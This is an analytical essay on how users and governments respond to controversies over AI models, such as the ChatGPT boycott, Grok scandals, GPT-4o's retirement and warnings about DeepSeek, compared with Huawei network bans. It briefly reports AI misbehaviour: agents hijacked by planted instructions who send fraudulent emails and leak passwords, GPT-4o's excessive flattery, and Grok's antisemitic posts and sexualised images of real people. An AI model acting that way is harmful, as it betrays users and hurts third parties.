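ChatGPT subscribers who already paid for Claude were more likely to cancel. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT on 31 December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had started without a Claude subscription were still paying for ChatGPT, compared with 72.5% of those who had started with both. Of the people who had started with both, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5% only ChatGPT. Leaving was easier for them because they already knew Claude, but they may also have preferred it for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon.

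Most users could have left ChatGPT without much trouble. Claude had a free version, and its cheapest paid plan cost $20 a month, the same as ChatGPT Plus. When Awan and colleagues asked 237 people which assistants they had used in the past six months, only 17.6% named just one. So the price or difficulty of switching probably doesn't explain why ChatGPT's use fell only slightly.

The boycott was also a protest against a company's conduct more than a model's behaviour, since the agreement didn't change how ChatGPT answered the people who deleted it. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) slightly weakens this point, because a model's unwillingness to refuse military requests is part of its behaviour. But the reports were about a system for the Pentagon, and they appeared in September, six months after the protest.

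Digiday points out that Anthropic weakened one of its safety commitments in the same week, dropping a firm pledge to pause training of more powerful models if it couldn't guarantee they were safe. That change drew much less attention than the quarrel with Hegseth, and new customers kept coming. Consumers apparently reacted to news of the dispute rather than closely comparing the two companies' policies.

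### Grok's posts and pictures

Grok's faults were in its own output, where anyone on Elon Musk's social network X could see them. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic comments there and called itself "MechaHitler". Platformer's *Grok is on the rocks* (2025) reports that the model seemed to search Musk's posts before it answered, which would have given users his opinions as well as the model's. On 16 July xAI said it had updated the model.

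Grok's daily revenue on Apple devices rose from $99,000 on 8 July to $419,000 on 11 July, and daily installs rose from 52,000 to 197,000, according to ProPakistani (2025), which used estimates from the research company Appfigures. The growth lasted through the summer, with monthly revenue after store fees rising from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August, according to Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (2025).

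These figures are almost useless for measuring the scandal's effect, because xAI released a much better model, Grok 4, on 9 July. It also introduced a $300-a-month subscription. About 1,070 people buying that plan on one day would account for the entire increase in daily revenue, even if many subscribers on cheaper plans had left over the scandal. On 14 July xAI added animated companions, which attracted more downloads. Some people may also have installed the app out of curiosity about the scandal. BusinessGhana's *Grok's AI companions drove downloads* reports that Grok was the third most popular app in Apple's American store on 12 July and 17th about a week later.

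A mass departure would probably still have shown up in the figures, and none did. We can't tell from them how many people would have joined if Grok had launched the same model without the posts. Some users told Awan and colleagues that they choose Grok because it has fewer restrictions, and a scandal like this may put them off less than it would ChatGPT's customers.

In January 2026 Grok caused a second scandal by producing sexualised images of real people, including children, when users on X asked for them. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it. The feature gave its users what they asked for but harmed the people in the pictures, who had no subscription to cancel. By June Grok had less than 5% of the market for AI assistants, according to The American Bazaar, but it had always been a small competitor, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether the images drove users away.

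The American government did not stop buying because of either scandal. MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns* found no effect of the antisemitic posts on xAI's government partnerships. In September 2026 the Pentagon gave its three million military and civilian workers access to Grok and ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Six months earlier it had dropped Anthropic for refusing to remove restrictions. It punished Anthropic for limiting use much more severely than it punished xAI for offensive output.

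### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many of them had come to like the older model's warm and agreeable manner and wanted to keep it, so they protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored the model within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and about 13% said the writer's work depended on it. Others objected mainly to losing the choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, so a small group may have been enough to change the company's decision. But OpenAI could also see how many people had stopped using the product,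 which outsiders could not.

Some of what these users defended was close to what OpenAI considered a fault. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. The company later described less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. The cancelling discount was negative for the protesters, who would have wanted a lower price to accept the replacement.

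Wu and Lai both use the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, when a dissatisfied customer leaves, and voice, when they complain. Complaining was the more promising option for people who wanted GPT-4o, because the model was closed and only OpenAI and its licensed partners could supply it. If its weights had been open, another host could have kept it running. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and this time it did not reverse the decision. Wu counted 61,846 original posts under the hashtag between August and March. ChatGPT's weekly users still grew from 800 million to 900 million between October and late February.

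Even while GPT-4o was available, users who selected it could get answers from another model. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model the user had selected. Users who cared deeply about a model's manner noticed such changes and discussed them in public.

### Bans and warnings about Chinese models

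Governments began to restrict DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and Taiwan and Australia barred its products from government devices. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful because it sent users' data to China, and asked them to consider removing it from their German stores.

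These measures mostly concern data and cover only certain users or DeepSeek's own service. An Australian civil servant can't put DeepSeek's app on an official phone, but an Australian company can still run the weights. A German company can use them through an American host even if the app disappears from both app stores. The restrictions could therefore move use to other hosts without reducing the spread of the models' values.

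DeepSeek's app remained popular worldwide. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek together accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. This total includes many countries that never restricted DeepSeek, so it can't show what happened in Italy or Germany. A better test would compare use of DeepSeek in Germany and in a similar country that took no action, before and after Germany's request in June 2025. If use of the app fell only in Germany while German traffic to other hosts of DeepSeek's weights rose, the request would have moved people to those hosts without stopping them from using the model.

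On 30 September 2025, CAISI warned that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives and exposed buyers to security risks. According to NIST, AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. By then, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

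The warning pleased members of Congress who wanted to ban DeepSeek from government devices by law. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quotes Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the warning would win more support from both parties for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act.

Private buyers seem to have largely ignored a government agency's warning about Chinese models. American companies sent more work to these models, which were handling more than half of the companies' tokens on OpenRouter within ten months of the warning. During the month when customers were boycotting ChatGPT over its maker's politics, the most used model on OpenRouter came from the Chinese company MiniMax, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

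The warning may have had an effect that these figures don't show. Use of Chinese models might have grown even faster without it, and some banks or hospitals may have quietly ruled them out. The warning also covered three DeepSeek models that newer ones soon replaced, so a buyer in July 2026 could reasonably have thought it out of date. Demirer and colleagues' records of individual hosts cover the months before and after the warning, so researchers could check whether customers moved from DeepSeek's own service to American hosts in October 2025.

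In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot was accused of distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. In a September advisory, the American government accused several Chinese developers of the same practice, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Moonshot's customers had little reason to leave over this. If the accusation is true, the American companies whose outputs Moonshot used bear the loss, while customers get some of those companies' model ability at a lower price. Distillation might also make a Chinese model's values more American, since models can pick up dispositions from the outputs they train on. Sanctions or a lawsuit could still cut off the supply, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep running them.

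Sales don't seem to have suffered. American companies spent more on Moonshot's open-weight models in September than on any other developer's, and Chinese models still processed more than half of OpenRouter's tokens two months after the advisory. Prices, new releases and the growth of agents were all pushing sales up during those months, so they could have hidden a modest loss of customers.

Public buyers must obey the ban however much the model would save them. Private buyers can ignore it unless they fear losing government contracts or facing an inquiry. Airbnb's chief executive defended the company's use of Qwen after two congressional committees wrote to him.

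Anthropic is a useful comparison because its products are American. Hegseth said he was designating the company a "supply-chain risk to national security", a label that usually goes to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. In Ramp's records, Anthropic's share of private businesses was still rising in July. Private buyers thus kept choosing both Chinese and American suppliers that Washington had attacked, which suggests that they judge such warnings by what the product does for them.

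### Why some bad news had more effect

The switching rule predicts that buyers will react most strongly when they can see a fault, suffer the harm themselves and can get a substitute at a similar price. None of these events met all three conditions.

| Event | Could users see the problem? | Who mainly bore the harm? | Was there a substitute at a similar price? | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
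| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | Yes, in the news | People the military might watch or attack | Yes | Small dip for ChatGPT, lasting gain for Claude |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Yes | People the posts insulted | Yes | Rose, with a new model |
| Grok's sexualised images | Yes | People in the pictures | Yes, for ordinary work | Under 5% of the market in June 2026 |
| Withdrawal of GPT-4o | Yes | Its users | No | ChatGPT kept growing |
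| CAISI's warning on DeepSeek | Only by testing | Buyers and their customers | Yes, by CAISI's figures | Chinese models' share rose |
| Distillation accusations | No | American developers | Only partly | No visible fall |

The ChatGPT boycott had the clearest effect on customers' choices, even though the harm its supporters feared would mostly fall on other people. Some consumers will evidently act on their principles when the news is prominent and leaving costs them almost nothing. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, whom QuitGPT's organisers quote, argues that the best boycotts are narrow and easy. The same consumers might have stayed with ChatGPT if Claude had cost ten times as much, and a company considering whether to leave a cheap Chinese model faces a choice closer to that one.

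CAISI's warning should have worried buyers more than the Pentagon agreement did, since a hijacked agent can give away the buyer's own passwords. There was also a cheaper American substitute, according to CAISI. But buyers couldn't see the weakness in ordinary use, and had to trust an agency whose department was promoting American AI. Many buyers probably never read the report. A widely reported theft through a hijacked Chinese model would be a better test of whether bad news reduces use, because the fault would be visible and the buyer would bear the loss.

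### Whom a ban protects

A government can test a model once on behalf of everyone, while each small company would have to pay for its own tests and might not know what to look for. CAISI needed simulated offices full of planted instructions to measure hijacking. A ban also protects people who have no say in the purchase, such as citizens whose records an agency feeds into a model. Customers can't always provide this protection. In the Grok case, the users who caused harm with the images were satisfied with the product. If a boycott as prominent as QuitGPT barely reduced ChatGPT's use, consumers are unlikely to punish a developer for a slant that most of them have never noticed.

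However, the companies that gain most from a ban on Chinese models are their American competitors. The complaint about distillation concerns harm to producers, whether or not it is justified. OpenAI's price cuts in July suggest that buyers benefit from Chinese competition even if they never use a Chinese model.

A ban by nationality is also a crude way to deal with values. It would leave NVIDIA's Bolt on sale even though its Chinese-language answers about Taiwan are slanted, and it might exclude a Chinese model that an American company had retrained and tested. Governments also have their own aims. The US government put a national security label on Anthropic because the company would not accept its terms, although nobody had shown that Claude was harming the people who bought it.

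A ban is easiest to justify on government devices, where the state is choosing its own tools and private buyers keep their choice. Removing an app from a store requires more justification, but it can make sense if the app sends personal data to a country where users have no legal protection. That reason doesn't apply when the same model weights run on a domestic host. To ban the weights everywhere, a government would need evidence that they cause harm wherever they run. If its purpose was to protect buyers, it would apply the same tests to American models.

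## A precedent: Huawei and ZTE network equipment

Western governments worried about cheap Chinese technology long before DeepSeek released R1. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE, make equipment that operators (the companies that sell phone and internet service) use to run their networks. Operators liked it because it was cheap and worked well, but American officials warned that the Chinese government could use it to spy on people or shut networks down. The warnings go back about fifteen years, long enough to see whether operators stopped buying the equipment voluntarily or only when governments made them.

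### How the equipment spread

In poorer countries Huawei could offer credit along with a low price. The state-owned China Development Bank gave it a $10 billion credit line for its foreign business in 2004 and raised that to $30 billion in 2009, so an African operator could buy a Huawei network with a Chinese loan. Huawei was also known for sending plenty of engineers to install and repair its equipment. By a common estimate, it built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks. It has since helped distribute DeepSeek's chatbot there. Many African operators probably had no comparable offer, so their choice is weak evidence that they didn't mind the risk of spying.

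The largest American operators bought little from either company, and in 2012 the House intelligence committee advised all American operators to avoid both. Small rural operators still invested in what The Verge describes as "cheap Huawei and ZTE gear". Equipment prices matter more to rural operators because each mast serves few customers.

Strand Consult's *Fact-Check* counts about 100 5G networks in the European Union. At the beginning of 2026, 60 used suppliers such as Samsung, Nokia and Ericsson, while about 30 still got between 35% and 100% of their radio equipment from Chinese suppliers. Deutsche Telekom's share was 58% in Germany and 100% in Austria, and Vodafone's was 53% in Germany and 100% in Romania. Strand Consult, a consultancy, has argued against Chinese equipment for almost nine years. *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026),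 which is on the other side of the argument, reports that 71% of the operators surveyed had launched a network in the past ten years with equipment from "high-risk" suppliers, chiefly Huawei and ZTE. Seven operator groups paid for that study, and GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of their trade body, produced it.

Outsiders seldom know how big the discount was, because operators keep their contracts secret. Shaikh reports in *UK Pulls Back on Security Endorsement of Huawei* that Huawei, which had the most to gain, told the American regulator that the country's networks could save $20 billion if Huawei could compete freely.

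### What officials feared and what inspectors found

A network carries people's calls and data, and its supplier keeps sending software updates and spare parts for years after the sale. Officials feared that Beijing could use this access to listen in, or order the supplier to cause a failure during a crisis. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law added to the worry because it requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. Under the European Union's 2026 draft law, regulators would consider whether a foreign government could make a supplier disrupt a service or hide vulnerabilities in a product, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026). Huawei has repeatedly denied that Beijing can use its equipment for spying.

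Britain tried to settle the matter by inspection. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in November 2010 under an arrangement between the company and the government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chaired its oversight board, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The inspectors could read Huawei's source code but struggled to confirm that the same code was running in British networks.

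In 2018 the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Huawei's equipment posed no threat to national security. In March 2019 it reported "serious and systematic defects" in the company's software engineering, as quoted in Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). Anyone who exploited the bugs could stop a network working, according to Fortune (2019), but the board did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

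The findings in the next year's report were no better. Inspectors had found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's broadband equipment, which they blamed on poor code and an old operating system, and British operators had to take "extraordinary action" to limit the risk. Huawei repaired the fault before anyone was known to have exploited it, but the South China Morning Post reports that the repair created a new "major issue". The board also described one flaw from 2019 as "of national significance", according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. A later report recorded progress in some areas but "no overall improvement" in software quality over three years, according to Total Telecom's *The good the bad and the unclear*.

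The dispute about deliberate back doors, hidden entrances that a maker leaves for itself or its government, continued after these findings. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that Vodafone had found back doors in Huawei equipment in Italy years earlier. Vodafone replied that Huawei had merely failed to remove a diagnostic function after development. In February 2020 American officials said Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through the interfaces meant for police wiretaps. Huawei denied it, and the officials published no technical evidence.

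A careful spy would make a back door look like a programming mistake, so inspectors who find only mistakes can't rule one out. Ordinary mistakes may also be enough for a spy to get in without a back door. Paperjam's *Turning away from Huawei, FTHome or ZTE* recalls that in 2025 attackers struck Post, an operator in Luxembourg, through a Huawei router. The engineering faults were therefore a good reason to worry about Huawei, whatever Beijing intended.

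British operators kept buying Huawei equipment after the board reported the defects, and their first 5G networks, which opened in 2019, ran partly on it. They may have reasoned that a national network failure would mostly hurt other people. Britain also had no such centre for Ericsson or Nokia, so the operators couldn't tell from the reports whether those companies' equipment had fewer bugs. The government wasn't much more alarmed, and in January 2020 it decided that operators could go on using Huawei for up to 35% of the outer part of their 5G networks.

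### Who made the operators give it up

Six months later the British government changed its mind because of American sanctions. In May 2020 the United States had restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and Britain's cyber security agency concluded that it could no longer vouch for Huawei equipment containing substitutes. In July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The responsible minister, Oliver Dowden, told Parliament that these measures and the earlier limits would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. The sanctions hurt Huawei's British business more than two years of published reports about its bad software had.

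In March 2020, President Trump signed a law under which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) pays small operators to remove and replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the operators' approved estimates came to $4.98 billion, so the money covered only about 38% of the cost. FCC commissioner Geoffrey Starks wrote in *Commissioner Starks Statement Applauding Rip and Replace Appropriation* that "we couldn't finish the job" until the programme had full funding. In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion.

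Operators had finished only 13 of the 126 projects in the FCC's programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment by December 2025, and 53 by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) gives 8 May 2026 as the deadline for most operators and says that most of those who missed it received extensions. By the end of May the FCC had approved claims for $1.49 billion, or 30% of the total funding. About 35% of the operators that recently sent updates had trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. Others were short of workers, delayed by weather, or waiting for permits.

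The operators that had bought the cheap equipment therefore paid little of the cost of removing it. In September 2026 the FCC repaid the loan (FCC, 2026), helped by an auction of radio frequencies. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026) says the auction attracted $3.57 billion in winning bids. The public could otherwise have spent that money on something else.

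The European Union relied on persuasion for longer. In 2020 it introduced the 5G toolbox, a set of measures that includes restricting or banning high-risk suppliers, but it left each country to decide whether to apply them, and only some did. In 2023 the European Commission endorsed the concerns about Huawei and ZTE and urged the rest to act, according to CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*. On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed making the restrictions binding in a revision of the Cybersecurity Act known as CSA2.

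The Commission's draft would give mobile operators 36 months to remove a supplier's components from key parts of their networks once the supplier was listed as high-risk (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026) reports that the European Parliament cut the deadline to two years, while Spain wanted four. National governments suggested a flexible deadline that would depend on the risk, the state of each network and the alternatives available (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). Seventeen chief executives of European operators warned that the rules could cost them up to €40 billion (Euronews, *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown*, 2026).

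At the end of November the governments dropped another part of the plan, which would have let the EU designate whole countries as security risks. They reportedly feared that China would retaliate against their trade. Governments, like operators, evidently consider what they could lose by offending a supplier. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* that the EU would keep the power to ban individual companies' equipment. The law has not yet passed. Strand Consult expects it to take effect in 2028, which would give operators until about 2031.

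The 60 European networks without Chinese radio equipment are the best evidence that buyers imposed some of the penalty themselves. Strand Consult says most operators understood the toolbox as a signal and chose other suppliers when they moved from 4G to 5G. It overstates the signal by saying that all 27 countries had agreed to phase the equipment out, since the toolbox was voluntary. But an operator that expects a ban has a good commercial reason to avoid the equipment even if it isn't worried about spying. Under the switching rule, the government had raised the harm that the operator itself expected to bear.

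Phone customers can't see who built the base station they're using, and almost nobody chooses an operator based on who made its equipment. Customers may not have shared in the savings from Chinese equipment. Strand Consult says the 30 or so operators that kept it don't charge less than the others or offer better networks.

### What exclusion did to prices and rollout

Most forecasts of the cost of a ban came from organisations that wanted it to look high. Huawei commissioned the forecasts by Oxford Economics (2020) and Frontier Economics. The GSMA, the operators' trade body, made its own in 2019, reported in The Express Tribune's *Europe's 5G to cost $62b more if Chinese vendors banned*. KPMG prepared its forecast with the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which represents Chinese companies. The European Commission, which wants the ban, produced a much lower figure, reported in *EU push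 to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official* (Huang, 2026).

| Forecast | Who paid for it or took part | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics, 2018 | Huawei | Up to A$2.1 billion more for Australia's 5G radio equipment |
| GSMA, 2019 | Operators' trade body | $62 billion more for Europe's 5G |
| Oxford Economics, 2020 | Huawei | Almost €3 billion a year more (19%) in 31 European countries |
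| KPMG, 2026 | Chinese companies' chamber of commerce | €57.4 billion in EU telecoms losses over five years |
| GSMA Intelligence, 2026 | Seven operator groups | €30 billion to €40 billion for removal in the EU |
| European Commission, 2026 | The EU | €10 billion to €13 billion for removal, mobile networks only |

The last two estimates are closer than they look. GSMA Intelligence's middle figure of €35 billion includes €16 billion for fixed broadband and the equipment that carries traffic between sites, both of which the Commission left out. For mobile networks alone, GSMA Intelligence estimates €19 billion and the Commission about €11.5 billion. GSMA Intelligence's upper figure of €40 billion assumes that every other operator would pay as much per connection as the seven groups that funded the study. By its own data, those groups were more likely than others to have used Chinese equipment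 (71% against 51%), so the upper figure is probably too high.

The remaining suppliers could also charge more after a ban, which would add to the cost of removal. GSMA Intelligence assumes the other suppliers would take over Huawei's and ZTE's customers in proportion to their current market shares. Each supplier would then lose fewer customers to rivals when it raised its price, so a higher price would be more profitable. Concentration in mobile equipment would rise from 2,901 to 4,816 on a standard index where 10,000 means one company has all the sales. GSMA Intelligence predicts that prices would rise by 24% for mobile equipment, 19% for fixed and 10% for transport, costing operators about €8.5 billion from 2027 to 2030. In one kind of fibre equipment, three high-risk suppliers have 70% of the world market, and their exit would probably leave Nokia as the only large supplier.

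GSMA Intelligence admits that this method is a screening tool, not a prediction, because it ignores new competitors and suppliers that expand. Strand Consult says that the number of major radio suppliers fell from more than twenty to a handful over two decades while prices generally declined. It also says that Europe accounts for only about 12% of world demand, and that operators in countries that have removed Chinese equipment have not seen price increases on this scale. These points are useful evidence, but electronics get cheaper anyway, and prices might have fallen faster with more suppliers.

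The evidence on delays is just as thin. Oxford Economics predicted a slower rollout across Europe, and Dowden predicted one in Britain. Strand Consult cites Denmark as a counterexample, since two of its three mobile networks once relied on Chinese equipment and several studies now rank its 5G as the best in Europe. Denmark is small, flat and rich, so a country like Romania might not manage as well.

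### What it cost to act late

In August 2018, Australia kept Huawei out of its 5G networks before operators had built them. In a study paid for by Huawei, Frontier Economics estimated that the lost competition would cost up to A$2.1 billion, and that operators with Huawei's older 3G and 4G equipment could face several billion more in switching costs. By these estimates, the ban cost less for operators that had not yet bought Huawei equipment.

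The American programme allows a rough comparison of early and late bans. If the replacement networks cost $5 billion and Chinese ones would have cost a quarter less, a ban before the operators bought anything would have cost them the $1.25 billion discount. A ban afterwards costs the whole $5 billion, four times as much. Operators do get newer equipment for the money, and if that saves them half the cost of a later upgrade, the late ban is only twice as expensive. The 25% discount is an assumption, and a smaller one would make the late ban relatively more expensive.

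The cost of removing the equipment depends heavily on its age. Strand Consult estimates that about 46,000 German mobile sites use Huawei's 5G radio equipment and that replacing it would cost about €50,000 a site. It puts the total at €2.5 billion, though its inputs give €2.3 billion. If the equipment lasts ten years and loses value evenly, removing it a year early wastes €5,000 a site, or €230 million across Germany. The difference between Parliament's two years and Spain's four would then be €460 million in Germany alone.

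Strand Consult considers such sums modest, at about €29 for each German, but they are less modest for the operators. Deutsche Telekom's share would be €1.1 billion. By Strand Consult's figures, the company normally spends about €300 million a year on radio equipment in Germany, so the work would take more than three and a half years of that budget. It could be finished by 2031, but only if the company starts well before the law takes effect.

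### Why AI models are easier to abandon

Giving up Qwen takes less work than giving up Huawei, which requires an operator to send crews up thousands of masts. A firm that stops using Qwen has to adjust its software and prompts and rerun its tests. The $20,000 assumed for this in the switching example is less than half the cost of replacing the radio equipment at one German site. Switching models requires no permit, and bad weather doesn't delay it. A host can run short of computers, but a customer can usually find another host.

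A government that waits for evidence about AI models therefore risks less than one that waited for evidence about Huawei equipment. If it decides in 2028 that a model is harmful, most firms should be able to replace it within months, and nobody will have to scrap equipment that still works. This advantage shrinks as firms build more of their work around one model.

Downloaded weights also free a buyer from the supplier, unlike network equipment. Operators depend on Huawei for updates, and each one could introduce a fault or a back door, so inspectors have to keep checking. Alibaba can't alter or switch off a copy of Qwen on a customer's own computer. A firm that has tested the file can rely on the results as long as it uses the same file in the same way. It also doesn't need to fear that Beijing will order the supplier to shut a service down.

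It does apply to customers of DeepSeek's own service, who are in much the same position as an operator with Huawei equipment. Foreign customers of closed American models are in that position too, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's best models in June 2026 showed. Independence from the supplier also means doing without its repairs. Huawei eventually repaired the faults that British inspectors found, but faults in an old copy of Qwen will remain unless its user trains it further or replaces it.

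Firms choosing an AI model also have more alternatives than mobile operators choosing network equipment. Without Huawei and ZTE, a European operator has three large suppliers of radio equipment to choose from. A firm that avoids Chinese models can choose among several American developers, some of whose models now cost very little. A ban on Chinese models would probably still raise prices by reducing competition.

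### Why their faults are harder to notice

Proof of a single back door would have severely damaged Huawei, because spying on customers is a crime and no operator could have defended buying its equipment. A slanted answer about Taiwan, by contrast, is legal in most countries. Even in CAISI's test, most of DeepSeek V3.1's answers gave users no reason to complain.

People can notice a network fault within minutes because their phones stop working. Luxembourg's authorities had an attack to investigate, but a customer who gets a false idea of Taiwan's history from an AI model has no reason to report anything.

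British inspectors could also read Huawei's code and identify specific faults, such as the old operating system, but nobody can read a model's weights this way. In both cases it can be hard to tell a mistake from something deliberate, though the inspectors could at least locate the faults in the code.

However, a model is much easier to test than a router when somebody already suspects a slant. Britain needed a special centre, years of work and Huawei's cooperation, while Ko found Qwen's position on Taiwan with ten questions and no permission from Alibaba. Source code is better for finding faults that nobody suspects, because an engineer reading it may notice one by accident.

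### Many small buyers instead of a few large ones

The EU needs to deal with about 30 networks to remove most of the Chinese radio equipment, and the American programme had 126 projects. No government has a list of the firms that use Qwen, which anyone can download free, and some users don't know that their product is built on a Chinese model. A government that wanted to pay firms to replace their Chinese models would have trouble finding them or checking that they had stopped using the models.

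Britain could also make Huawei pay for its own inspection, because Huawei wanted the government's approval to sell to a few valuable customers. A developer that gives its weights away has much less reason to pay for an inspector, and a single firm that uses the weights is too small to demand one.

On the other hand, large buyers can resist restrictions. The seventeen chief executives who opposed the European plan run networks that governments need, so their warnings about cost and disruption are hard to ignore. Thousands of small firms using Qwen would find it harder to organise, though the American companies that run Chinese models for them, the closest equivalent to the telecom operators, could lobby on their behalf. A government that wanted to restrict a model would probably start with these hosts, since a few cloud companies serve many firms, but that would not affect firms that had already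 downloaded the weights.
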